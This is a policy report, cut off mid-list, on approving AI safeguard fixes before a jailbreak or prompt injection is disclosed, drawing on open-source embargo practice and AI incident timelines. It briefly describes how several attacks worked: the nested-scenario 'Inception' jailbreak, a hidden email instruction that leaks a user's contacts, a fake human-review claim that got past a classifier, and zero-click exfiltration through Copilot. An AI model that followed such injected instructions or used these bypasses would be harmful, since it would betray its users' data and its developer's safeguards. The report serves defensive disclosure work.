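# Approving AI safety fixes before a vulnerability is disclosed

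## What it means to approve a fix before disclosure

AI developers build safeguards against misuse into their models, and outside researchers keep finding ways around them. A researcher who finds one will often tell the developer privately. The developer then confirms the problem, builds a fix, has someone review it and releases it. The model usually stays in service during this time, so anyone else who finds the same weakness can exploit it. Advance approval is one way to shorten the wait. Reviewers do some of their work before any report arrives, so that a familiar kind of fix can be released at once when a familiar kind of failure is reported.

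### The terms

"Flaw" is the broadest word for what the researcher has found. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common system for reporting flaws, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a written or unwritten policy on the safety or security of an AI system. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. Security professionals use "vulnerability" for a flaw that somebody could exploit. A mitigation is any change that reduces the harm a flaw can do, whether or not it removes the flaw. "Fix" is the everyday word for a mitigation, though it can suggest that the flaw is gone when it isn't.

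A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, describes one called "Inception" in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The user asks the model to imagine a scenario, then steers it into a second one in which it behaves as though it had no safety rules. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, but universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, are not rare. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by the AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave, cites work by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, public techniques.

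In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* gives the example of a phishing email with a hidden instruction to send out all the user's contact information. When the user asks an assistant to sort the unread mail, the assistant reads the instruction along with everything else and sends the contacts to the attacker.

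Developers use safety classifiers to defend against both kinds of attack. These are smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Much of what follows is about classifiers because a developer can retrain or adjust one without changing the large model behind it.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the developer about a vulnerability first and publishes on an agreed date, normally after a fix exists. The agreed period of silence before publication is called the embargo. According to *Vulnerability Management*, from the open-source cloud software project OpenStack, the embargo is meant to allow time to prepare a solution and to pass it to distributors and service providers who need longer to install it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an older norm in cybersecurity, under which an embargo lasted a few months and the researcher could then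 publish. They complain that AI companies' bug-bounty programmes, which pay researchers for findings, have replaced this with confidentiality agreements that have no end date.

### Where the days go

After someone reports a flaw, the developer confirms that the attack works, judges how severe it is, and builds, reviews and releases a fix. Then somebody discloses the flaw publicly.

In an invented case, a report comes in on 1 March and staff reproduce the attack the same day. On 2 March they judge it serious. Engineers spend nine days, from 3 to 11 March, building a fix. A reviewer checks it on 12 March, it goes live on 13 March, and the researcher publishes a week later. If the reviewer had approved this type of fix in January, the engineers would still have finished on 11 March, but the fix would have gone live on 12 March, one day earlier.

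Advance approval removes only the wait for review, so the time it saves depends on how long that wait would have been. If a fix takes one day to build and would then wait nine days for a committee, advance approval moves its release from 13 March to 4 March. Someone must still check that the fix is of the type the committee approved.

The value of advance approval depends on how long a fix takes to build, which is disputed. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, advance approval is close to worthless for jailbreaks, because review is a small part of the total time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, in which case review may well be the longest step. Outsiders can't tell who is right,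 because developers do not routinely publish how fast they respond. In the best-documented recent case, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier eighteen days after a US export-control order led it to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model, but the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does not separate the days of building from the days of review and talks with the government.

Approving a fix in advance cannot prevent two kinds of delay. The first occurs when nobody has a quick fix for a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks treats the lack of any near-term mitigation as a reason to raise the severity. The second occurs when nobody acts on a report, so even an approved fix goes unused. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received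 only an automated reply.

When review is the bottleneck, each day of delay now matters more than it used to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic cut the time it gives other companies to repair serious software bugs found by its models from 90 days to 30. Anthropic reasoned that if one model can find a bug, it is increasingly likely that another model will find it too. The policy covers ordinary software, but the same concern applies to jailbreaks built from public techniques, because the person who reported one may not be the only person who has it.

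### Three things called pre-approval

People use "pre-approval" for three different arrangements, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what the approver had seen when they approved.

Under patch pre-approval, the approver has seen the finished fix. The practice belongs to open-source software, where code review normally happens in public and an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch. OpenStack's *Vulnerability Management Process* therefore has reviewers read the completed patch privately and "pre-approve it for merging", so that the public review on disclosure day goes quickly. This shortens the time attackers have between when the patch is shown and when it is in place. It doesn't shorten the nine days of building, and the reviewer still needs a day after the engineers finish.

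Approving a type of fix in advance is bolder, because the fix does not exist yet. The approver has seen only a description and a set of limits, perhaps with test results from earlier fixes of the same type. For example, a developer's safety committee might agree in January that the engineer on duty may make a certain classifier stricter, provided the classifier blocks no more than a stated share of harmless requests and the change expires after a week. When a vulnerability report arrives in March, the engineer checks the case against those terms and acts.

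Under emergency authority, the approver has not seen any of the fix. The organisation has approved a person, whom it trusts to act first and answer for it later. Reviewers still examine the fix, but only after its release, when it already affects users.

Real policies don't always say which of these they mean. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic has promised to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". That is the nearest thing to acting ahead of full review that a leading developer has put in writing about jailbreaks. But Anthropic did not list the mitigations or say who may release them. If the company has a menu of measures that reviewers have already tested, this is advance approval. If the staff on duty are to use their judgement, it is emergency authority. The two would look identical to a user on the night, and they carry quite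 different risks. (Either way, confirming the attack and judging its severity still come first.)

OpenStack's reviewers could read the actual patch before they approved it. Their record is evidence that private review of a finished fix can work, but we can infer very little from it about whether AI developers can safely approve a fix that nobody has written. Since the two practices share a name, people may overlook this difference and argue that AI developers can safely pre-approve fixes because open-source projects have done so for years.

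A developer can use more than one of these approaches on the same flaw. It might use an advance approval to put a crude, reversible block in place within the hour, then give the lasting fix an ordinary review while the block holds. This arrangement provides much of the practical case for advance approval, since a temporary mitigation only has to be good enough for a few days.

### Why a safeguard is not a patch

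Quick, reversible measures are realistic for a company that hosts its own AI model, because it can change the model for everyone at once and undo the change just as fast. This is harder for the maintainers of open-source software. Thousands of organisations run their own copies of a program like OpenStack, and each has to install the patch before it is safe. When the security firm Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits the damage from prompt injection, OpenAI repaired it on its own servers and users had nothing to install, TechRadar reports. A developer cannot do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, because it has no access to the copies.

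That repair, however, was to ordinary web code. Pop-up windows could escape a restricted area of the page, and a programmer can read a change to that sort of permission and work out whether it closes the gap. Reviewers can rarely check a fix to a model's safeguards this way. A retrained classifier is a very large set of numbers, and no reviewer can tell by reading them whether they are right. The reviewer has to run attacks and harmless requests through the classifier and measure how often it flags each.

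Anthropic says the classifier it trained for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Suppose the figure were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent. An attacker who tried a hundred times would then have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, monitoring may catch someone who tries a hundred times, and Anthropic says the little that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, persistence helps an attacker more against a defence that blocks most attempts than against a corrected line of code. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, repeats Microsoft's caution that a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone alters or repeats it.

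Altered versions of the technique are the larger worry. Anthropic's 99% applies to the specific technique in the report. It doesn't cover variants that produce the same behaviour with different wording, and an attacker whose first method is blocked will naturally look for one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an older report on machine-learning vulnerabilities that patches often fix the problem only partly and are expensive or reduce performance, and argued that disclosures should therefore put mitigations ahead of patches. That judgement has held up well, but CSET's view that attacks on such systems were brittle and served better as warnings than as viable threats has not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to Russian cybercriminals who already use jailbreaks.

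If a code patch breaks something for legitimate users, that is a bug in the patch, but a stricter classifier routinely blocks harmless requests, and developers plan for this. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that its classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company can widen or narrow this margin. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and the retrained classifier then flagged even more routine coding and debugging. In biology, Anthropic accepted in advance that legitimate users' questions would often be blocked and passed to a less capable model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of these false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

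If a service handles ten million harmless coding requests a day (an invented figure), a fix that wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of them stops 50,000 a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the jailbreak is. A reviewer in March would know this, but nobody knows it in January, when the committee signs the approval. The committee can only guess at the danger by tying the permission to a level of severity.

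How much a reviewer can learn about a fix from its type alone varies a great deal. If the fix is to widen a safety margin, a reviewer can test the widest permitted setting, measure how many harmless requests it blocks, and know fairly well how many a narrower setting would block. How much of an unfamiliar attack it will stop is less certain. Retraining the classifier on examples of the new attack is also a type of fix, but approving it means approving a procedure whose result might work very well or might refuse a tenth of all debugging questions, and nobody can tell which until engineers have trained the classifier and someone has tested it. The case for advance approval therefore has to be made separately for each failure, by asking whether a review done beforehand would be as good as one done afterwards.

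## How open-source projects review a fix in private

Open-source projects have reviewed security fixes in private for well over a decade. They publish their procedures and often their mistakes, so outsiders can judge how well private review works. Nobody can yet do this for AI companies. OpenStack, a collection of many separate programs, has one of the more detailed procedures. In 2012 its security team got a fix wrong and publicly explained why.

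### OpenStack's procedure

A Vulnerability Management Team handles OpenStack's security reports. OpenStack keeps the team small on purpose, so that few people learn of a flaw early, and members who work for companies that use the software do not warn their employers. One member coordinates each report, in these steps:

1. Someone reports the flaw by encrypted email or in a private entry in the bug tracker. The coordinator marks the entry as embargoed, with an end date 90 days away, and gives access to the security reviewers for the affected program.
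2. A developer writes a fix and attaches it to the private entry instead of sending it to the public code-review system.
3. Core reviewers, who have the authority to accept changes to that program, read the fix privately. They either ask for changes or pre-approve it.
4. The coordinator writes a short description of the flaw, has the reporter and the project's leader check it, and requests a CVE number, the standard label for a known vulnerability.
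5. The coordinator emails the description and the fix to Linux distributors, cloud companies and others who depend on OpenStack, along with a disclosure date. They can prepare the fix, but OpenStack asks them not to install it yet.
6. At 15:00 UTC on that date the coordinator opens the entry to the public and developers put the fix into public review. A core reviewer who has agreed to be on hand approves it quickly, because reviewers have already read it. The coordinator publishes the security advisory shortly afterwards.

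The procedure covers simple changes too. The fix for one bug reported on Launchpad, a tracker that OpenStack uses, was to undo an earlier change. A colleague still told the developer to attach the fix to the private bug entry and get it pre-approved there before anything went into public review.

OpenStack gives distributors 5 to 10 business days' notice before disclosure, though another passage of the same document gives 3 to 5, so practice may vary. It avoids disclosing flaws on Mondays, Fridays and holidays. Distributors need the notice period to package the fix, but they can also use it to check the fix. In its standard email, OpenStack promises to merge the patches on the disclosure date "unless a flaw is discovered in them". Distributors don't have to check the fix, but this is the widest review it gets before the flaw becomes public.

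If 90 days pass without a fix, or if significant details leak, the coordinator ends the embargo and the work continues in public. OpenStack often gives up on secrecy much earlier, advising developers to work in the open on anything that takes more than about two weeks or needs a complex patch. Some problems need help from more people than can sensibly be added to a private entry, and OpenStack accepts that the extra burden of working in secret can outweigh a brief head start over attackers. Private review therefore suits small fixes that a few people can understand. An AI developer might retrain a classifier in under two weeks, but the result would not be a simple patch.

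### The fix that failed in 2012

On 7 November 2012 the team published advisory OSSA-2012-017 about a flaw in Glance, the part of OpenStack that stores the disk images used to start virtual machines. Any logged-in user could delete other people's images, unless someone had specially protected them. The team rated the impact as high and linked to fixes for the Essex, Folsom and Grizzly versions.

The next day, Bryant (2012) reported two problems on behalf of the team in *Authentication bypass for image deletion*. Developers had not merged the Essex fix when the advisory came out, and they later merged a different version, so anyone who had installed the first one had to replace it. More seriously, the Folsom and Grizzly fixes closed the hole only in v1, one of the two interfaces through which Glance accepts requests, so an attacker could still delete images through the other, v2.

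The advice to users was also wrong. The team had told operators of Folsom and Grizzly that they were vulnerable only if they exposed the v1 interface. On 9 November Bryant issued a correction, with an additional CVE number, saying that every Folsom and Grizzly deployment was vulnerable. For two days, operators who had switched off v1 had good reason to think they were safe, while anyone could read the public fix for v1 and wonder whether v2 had the same vulnerability.

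In *Upcoming Improvements to Security Patch Handling*, Bryant blamed the process for reviewers missing this. They had been discussing fixes in comments on the private bug, which is much clumsier than reviewing code in Gerrit, the system OpenStack uses for public review. The full set of automated tests ran in public, so nobody ran a security fix through it until release day. Bryant announced a private copy of Gerrit where reviewers could review fixes and run the tests in advance. Whether or not that plan was carried out, OpenStack's current procedure still has developers attach fixes to the private bug.

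OpenStack later adopted a rule about tests. Its *Repositories Overseen* lists what a program's developers must agree to before the Vulnerability Management Team takes charge of the program's security bugs. They should have automated tests for important features, and reviewers must be able to run those tests on their own machines during an embargo. OpenStack explains that developers rush an approved fix through public review on disclosure day, so a new bug could easily slip in, and the team would then have to issue more corrections.

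The rule is sensible, but it would probably not have prevented the v2 mistake. Automated tests mostly show whether a change has broken something that used to work. Catching the open v2 interface would have required a test that tried to delete another user's image through v2, and presumably nobody had thought to write one. It would have helped if a reviewer had asked whether the same request could arrive by another route. That is less likely with fewer reviewers, but OpenStack tells teams with more than five core reviewers to choose a smaller group for private bugs, because each extra person might leak the secret.

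### Testing without being seen

Other projects also have trouble running tests on private fixes. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, lets maintainers fix a vulnerability in a temporary private copy of a project (a "private fork"). In *Securing software, together* (2019), the company said that these forks would in future support continuous integration (CI), the automated tests that run whenever someone proposes a change.

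According to GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability*, CI systems cannot access private forks, and GitHub does not run its usual checks on changes there. GitHub also ignores any protection rules the maintainers have set for the main code when they merge the fix into it. A project that normally refuses to merge anything that fails a test might therefore merge a security fix without running the test.

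GitHub does not yet let tests run in private forks, though it proposed this in a January 2023 roadmap item (GitHub, 2023). It observed that without tests, maintainers release a fix, find that it has bugs, and then release "a fix for the fix". GitHub closed the item, and in a 2026 discussion with maintainers it said it was still working on the feature and could not promise a date. A test system sends messages to outside applications and runs code from people the maintainers may not fully trust, and either could reveal the flaw. For now, GitHub says, maintainers either merge untested patches or keep a separate private copy outside its security tools. One maintainer in the discussion won't use the forks because they can't run tests. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has said much the same, though he didn't consider it a big obstacle for his project.

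Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has servers where developers can test a change before adding it to the code, but anyone can see what they run there. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* therefore asks developers to test security fixes on their own machines as far as possible. A developer who needs the shared servers should leave out the test that triggers the vulnerability and hide the fix among unrelated changes, perhaps described as a performance improvement. As a result, reviewers and testers have less information than they would for an ordinary bug.

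Secrecy also slows developers down. In *Invisible Work of OpenStack*, Faulkner (2022), who led one of OpenStack's projects, writes that developers under an embargo lose their usual tools and process, which Faulkner calls "a huge amount of developer time and frustration to pay for secrecy". In the case Faulkner recounts, two tools were deleting secrets from the configuration of virtual machines. People used the tools only for testing, so few were at risk, and a patch could not restore the deleted secrets. The project decided against an embargo, and its developers reproduced the bug, fixed it and released new versions on the same day. The bug was an easy one, so the case is weak evidence of how much faster public work is in general, but it does show that a project can weigh the burden of secrecy for each bug rather than embargo them all.

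### When secrecy stops being worth it

Linux developers have long kept embargoes short. *Security bugs*, the policy for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), allowed developers to hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only for testing and large rollouts that needed coordination. These limits are hard to compare with OpenStack's 90 days, because OpenStack counts from the report and the kernel developers counted from when a robust fix existed.

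The companies and volunteer groups that package Linux for users get their early warnings through a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall, which hosts the list, accepts embargoes of at most 14 days and prefers fewer than 7. Someone who finds a kernel flaw must tell the kernel's security team first and wait for the fix before telling the list, so that the secret spreads only when the distributors can do something with it. (OpenStack sends its advance notices to this list too. Ten business days are normally fourteen calendar days, so its longest notice just fits.)

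In 2026 the kernel developers went further and stopped keeping many fixes secret. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, the kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by March. Most were sound, but many were duplicates, because different people were running the same AI tools on the same code and could not see one another's reports. Torvalds, who leads kernel development, wrote in May that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed new rules that month to separate bugs that need private handling from ordinary ones.

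A fuller rewrite of the rules followed in November. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) explains that the private list is now for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and pose an imminent threat to many users. People who find a bug with AI send the fix and its description to the public lists straight away. They privately send the maintainers the code that triggers the bug, and leave the details of how to exploit it out of the public message. The developers say that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody" because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day.

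The rewrite also addresses testing. It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* points out that several groups of kernel developers hold back a publicly posted fix until it passes automated tests, and that an automated reviewer called Sashiko also checks the postings. A fix submitted privately skips both, and a developer still has to post it publicly afterward.

Whether it is safe to publish a fix before users have installed it depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If they do, an embargo only gives them more time to use it. Otherwise, they can learn from the public fix where to look while most machines are still vulnerable. The kernel's security team is relying on its own experience of duplicate reports. Those reports are good evidence that other researchers find the same bugs, but the team has not published how often this happens. The rule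 may also expose an unusual bug that only one person's tool would have found.

Mozilla's developers add fixes to public code before the next version of Firefox reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix in the meantime. Mozilla therefore has a step called security approval, which comes after ordinary code review. The developer answers questions about how easily someone could deduce the flaw from the patch, which older versions have the flaw, and how likely the patch is to break something. An approver then decides when the patch should go in and whether the developer should hold back the tests or bundle the patch with other work.

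Mozilla used to require this step for every security bug rated high or critical, and for every unrated one. Under its *Security Bug Approval Process*, developers now need approval only when a flaw could let an attack escape from the restricted part of Firefox that displays web pages into the main part that controls the browser. They can add most other fixes without asking. Mozilla explains that disguising a patch used to slow attackers down, but AI tools can now analyse most fixes, find the flaw and in many cases write working attack code. It would therefore rather get fixes to users quickly.

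Of all these rules, Mozilla's comes closest to advance approval. Mozilla decided beforehand that, for whole classes of bug, developers don't need approval for when and how they release a patch. Developers who are unsure which class a bug belongs to should request approval anyway. Another developer still reads each finished patch before it is added to the code, so an AI developer could cite Mozilla's rule as a precedent only for settling the timing of a release in advance.

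### Who may install the fix early

OpenStack asks distributors to wait until disclosure day to install a fix, and Openwall forbids members of linux-distros from giving undocumented fixes to their customers. Xen, a hypervisor (software that lets cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one computer), takes a different approach. Its developers give cloud companies and distributors early warning through a private list.

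Under Xen Project's *Security policy*, the project normally takes one working week to prepare the fix, then gives members of its predisclosure list two more before publication. The security team normally lets members install the fix during those two weeks. The project's standard wording for advisories allows this even on public systems with untrusted users. The team refuses only when the fix would change the system's behavior in a way that could help someone rediscover the flaw.

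The project clarified this policy after a serious vulnerability in 2014, XSA-108. eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure* reports that Amazon, Rackspace and IBM SoftLayer all had to reboot their public clouds to apply the fix, and describes the operation as orderly and the risk to users as small or nonexistent. In the discussion that followed, Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014), Ian Jackson saw no practical reason to forbid early installation. Lars Kurth agreed that "a lot more users would be at risk" without it, but warned that someone might work out the vulnerability by studying the systems as companies patched them.

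A company that hosts its own AI model is in much the same position as these cloud companies. It can protect its users before the flaw is published and has little reason to wait for disclosure day. It also runs the risk that Kurth described. If a model refuses a kind of request that it answered the day before, people who probe it regularly may notice and guess what the developer has blocked. The blocked technique is then of little use on that model, though an attacker might look for a variant. The greater danger is to other companies whose models have the same weakness and no fix yet. This is a realistic worry because CERT/CC's "Inception" jailbreak worked on services from several developers.

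### What an AI developer could copy

OpenStack requires each team to name who can confirm a security report and pre-approve a fix, and another person the coordinator can contact when a serious report gets stuck. An AI developer could easily do the same, and it would be an improvement on the automated reply that Barton-Cooper received from xAI.

AI developers could also use a time limit on secrecy. Under OpenStack's rule, the report becomes public after 90 days even if nobody has found a fix, which gives developers a reason to keep working on one. The confidentiality agreements in AI bug-bounty programmes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise have no such end date. The right limit for a jailbreak might be quite different, since open-source projects set theirs partly by how long distributors need to package a fix. An AI developer could also copy the kernel's separate, much shorter limit that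 starts when the fix is ready.

How useful an agreed release hour is depends on who runs the model. OpenStack needs one because publishing a fix exposes everyone who has not yet installed it. A company that hosts its own model can deploy the fix before disclosing the flaw. It would still want an agreed hour if other companies host copies of the model or share the flaw, or if it wants the people who can undo a bad fix to be at work when the fix goes live.

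Xen Project's security team sometimes has to make controversial decisions during an embargo, when it cannot consult the wider community, and it promises to disclose those decisions once the embargo ends. An AI developer that used an advance approval could usefully copy this rule by publishing who invoked the approval, for what, and whether the fix stayed within the approval's limits.

AI companies can test a fix in private more easily than open-source projects can. Bryant's team could not run its full tests in secret because its test system was public, and GitHub's maintainers are in much the same position today. An AI company's own test systems are already private, so during an embargo it can run every attack and every harmless request it has against a new classifier without showing them to outsiders. Lack of time would be its only good excuse for releasing an untested fix.

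AI safety fixes do not get the public second review that OpenStack's fixes do, and this is a serious loss. OpenStack's reviewers can approve a fix quickly on disclosure day partly because anybody can read it from then on. In 2012, the gap in v2 was found within about a day of publication. An AI developer does not publish its classifier, and outsiders could learn little from reading it anyway. They can find a gap only by attacking the live model, and the people with the strongest motive to do that are the ones the fix is supposed to stop. A developer that wants a similar review has to arrange it, for example by giving a few independent testers access to the fix before release, or as soon as it goes live if there is no time.

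## Choosing which AI failures and fixes to clear in advance

A developer that wants to approve fixes in advance first needs a list of the changes it can make to a model that people are already using. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up an early list in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Few people had then written publicly about what to do once a dangerous model was in service. They sorted the options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting what the model can do, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. They focused on catastrophes, but most of the options would work just as well against an ordinary jailbreak.

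O'Brien and colleagues also wanted companies to make many of the decisions beforehand by writing down, for each threat, what evidence should trigger a response and what the response should be. In one of their examples, a company learns that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it and to move everyone else back to the previous generation. The company has prepared for this decision, but it still has to make it at the meeting, so the plan falls short of advance approval. The framework goes further where a person would be too slow. A filter should be able to block instructions for making a pathogen without human approval, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user.

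### What a developer can change

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, has since described the safeguards its members use or are researching. Most of the fixes in the table below adjust one of these safeguards. A classifier typically scores each request and blocks those whose score reaches a set threshold. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

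The speeds are rough estimates, since developers rarely publish them. The estimates apply only if the developer has already built the controls and kept the old versions.

| Fix | Time to take effect | Undoing it | Whom it affects | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a classifier's threshold | Minutes to hours | Restore the old number | People whose requests score near the threshold | Harmless requests on the same subject |
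| Retrain the classifier | Days to weeks | Restore the old classifier | Anyone who asks about the subject | Harmless requests, in places that are hard to predict |
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text | Users of the developer's own app; other companies often write their own prompts | Tone and unrelated behaviour |
| Switch off a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Switch it back on | Users of that feature | Any work that relies on it |
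| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | Minutes to hours | Change the routing back | People whose requests the classifier flags | Quality of answers |
| Restrict or verify users | Minutes to block an account, weeks to build a verification system | Restore access | The blocked or unverified users | Legitimate work by people who cannot prove who they are |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours | Release the newer version again | Everyone | Improvements since then, including repairs to other flaws |
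| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Roll back | Everyone | Almost any behaviour |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Restore access, though some customers may have left | Everyone | Every application built on it |

The work needed to retrain a classifier can vary greatly with the kind of classifier, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three. Some developers give a language model written instructions for judging requests, which is simple to set up but expensive to run on a lot of traffic. Others train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to develop but costs less to run. A linear probe is a much simpler classifier that uses the main model's internal calculations instead of the text. Probes are cheap and often quick to retrain, though they may miss attacks unlike those in their training examples. A developer that relies on probes might build a fix much faster than usual,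 so waiting for review would make up more of the delay.

Sending requests to a weaker model seems the gentlest fix because the user still gets an answer, but it helps only if the weaker model can't do the same harm. When the new classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities that the reported jailbreak had got out of Fable 5, and could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reasonably offers this as evidence that the jailbreak was minor. It also means that changing the model achieves little for this behaviour, and any real protection has to come from the safeguards on Opus 4.8.

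A developer can restrict one group of users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. The export-control order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 applied to foreign nationals, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order forced it to disable both Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for all customers. With a working verification system, it might have kept the models running for some of them. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that people can fabricate credentials and that vetting by hand is difficult at scale.

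Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses had built anything on either. They suspect that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that have been in use for longer. They propose that developers agree on a fallback with customers beforehand, especially where an outage could endanger people, and put it in the contract. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. A developer that has done this can approve a withdrawal in advance with a much better idea of what will break.

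### How long fixes have taken

Most published dates come from the company that made the fix or the researchers who found the flaw. The fastest fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test the product's security. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. The agency that houses CAISI confirmed the joint work in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but did not say how long the fix took.

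In this case, the slow step came before CAISI reported the vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to attackers. After more analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. If CAISI had reported the vulnerabilities before that analysis, OpenAI's staff might reasonably have graded them as minor, and an advance approval reserved for serious flaws would not have applied.

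Another flaw in the same product took longer to fix. The security firm Aurascape says it told OpenAI on 4 August 2025 about a way to manipulate the temporary machine the agent works on. OpenAI confirmed the flaw the same day and patched it within two weeks. Nearly all of that time therefore went into building, reviewing and releasing the patch, but Aurascape's announcement doesn't list how long each step took.

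The 2026 case with the clearest dates is AgentForger, a flaw that the security firm Zenity found in ChatGPT's agents. An attacker could plant an invisible agent that took orders by email, used services the victim had already connected, and emailed back the results. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity disclosed the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June, and that OpenAI accepted the findings within a day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. It also says the repair took three days, which would fit those dates if the count starts at acceptance. Since 4 June was a Thursday, the fix came about two working days after the report, and again most of that time went to building, reviewing and releasing it.

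EchoLeak took far longer. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email a prompt injection that made Copilot leak internal information without the user clicking on anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) recounts that the security firm Aim found and reported the flaw in January 2025, then published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had dealt with it. Microsoft said no customers were affected, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*.

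TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* accounts for some of the five months. It reports that Microsoft had a quick fix ready by April but delayed it when engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. The first fix therefore took up to three months to build. This is the only case here in which a finished fix is known to have been held back. Permission to release a partial fix might have protected users some weeks earlier, although attackers could still have used whatever routes the engineers found in May. Aim's chief technology officer thought five months was on the "very high side of something like this".

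No one published how long review took in any of these cases. Companies and their partners like to publicise quick repairs, so a typical repair may well be slower.

### The dispute over jailbreaks

These four flaws were all in the software around a model, such as its handling of links, connected services and temporary machines. They are weak evidence about jailbreaks, which exploit how the model or its classifiers respond to language. Google regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work and relies on the reporting tools inside its products instead of a disclosure programme.

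Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report Google's view, tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints states that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Both have a place to describe the answer a jailbreak produced, but not how the jailbreak worked. Advance approval would therefore fail even if Google had a fix ready, because staff could see that something had gone wrong but not which kind of attack had caused it.

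A laboratory experiment supports their claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, but developers' own accounts offer some support both for and against it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks by CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the material could get it past an early classifier entirely, and Anthropic patched that flaw. They also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to evade Anthropic's usual detection, and this time the company restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness.

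OpenAI's fixes were similarly mixed. Between May and August 2025, it handled more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI about its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering changes to the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to extra training for classifiers. Neither company says how long the individual repairs took.

Google and its critics may be talking about different tasks. Making a model resist jailbreaks in general could easily take years of research, while blocking a newly reported technique may take days. Advance approval only requires the quicker task to be possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better argument on that narrower question, and a long research programme is a poor reason to refuse reports in the meantime. But a quick block is of little use if attackers can soon get round it.

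### Four conditions for advance approval

Advance approval should cover a particular fix for a particular kind of failure. A pair is a good candidate if it meets four conditions:

1. Staff can recognise the failure from a report, with a few hours of checking at most.
2. The fix is known to work on that kind of failure, because reviewers have tried it on several past examples.
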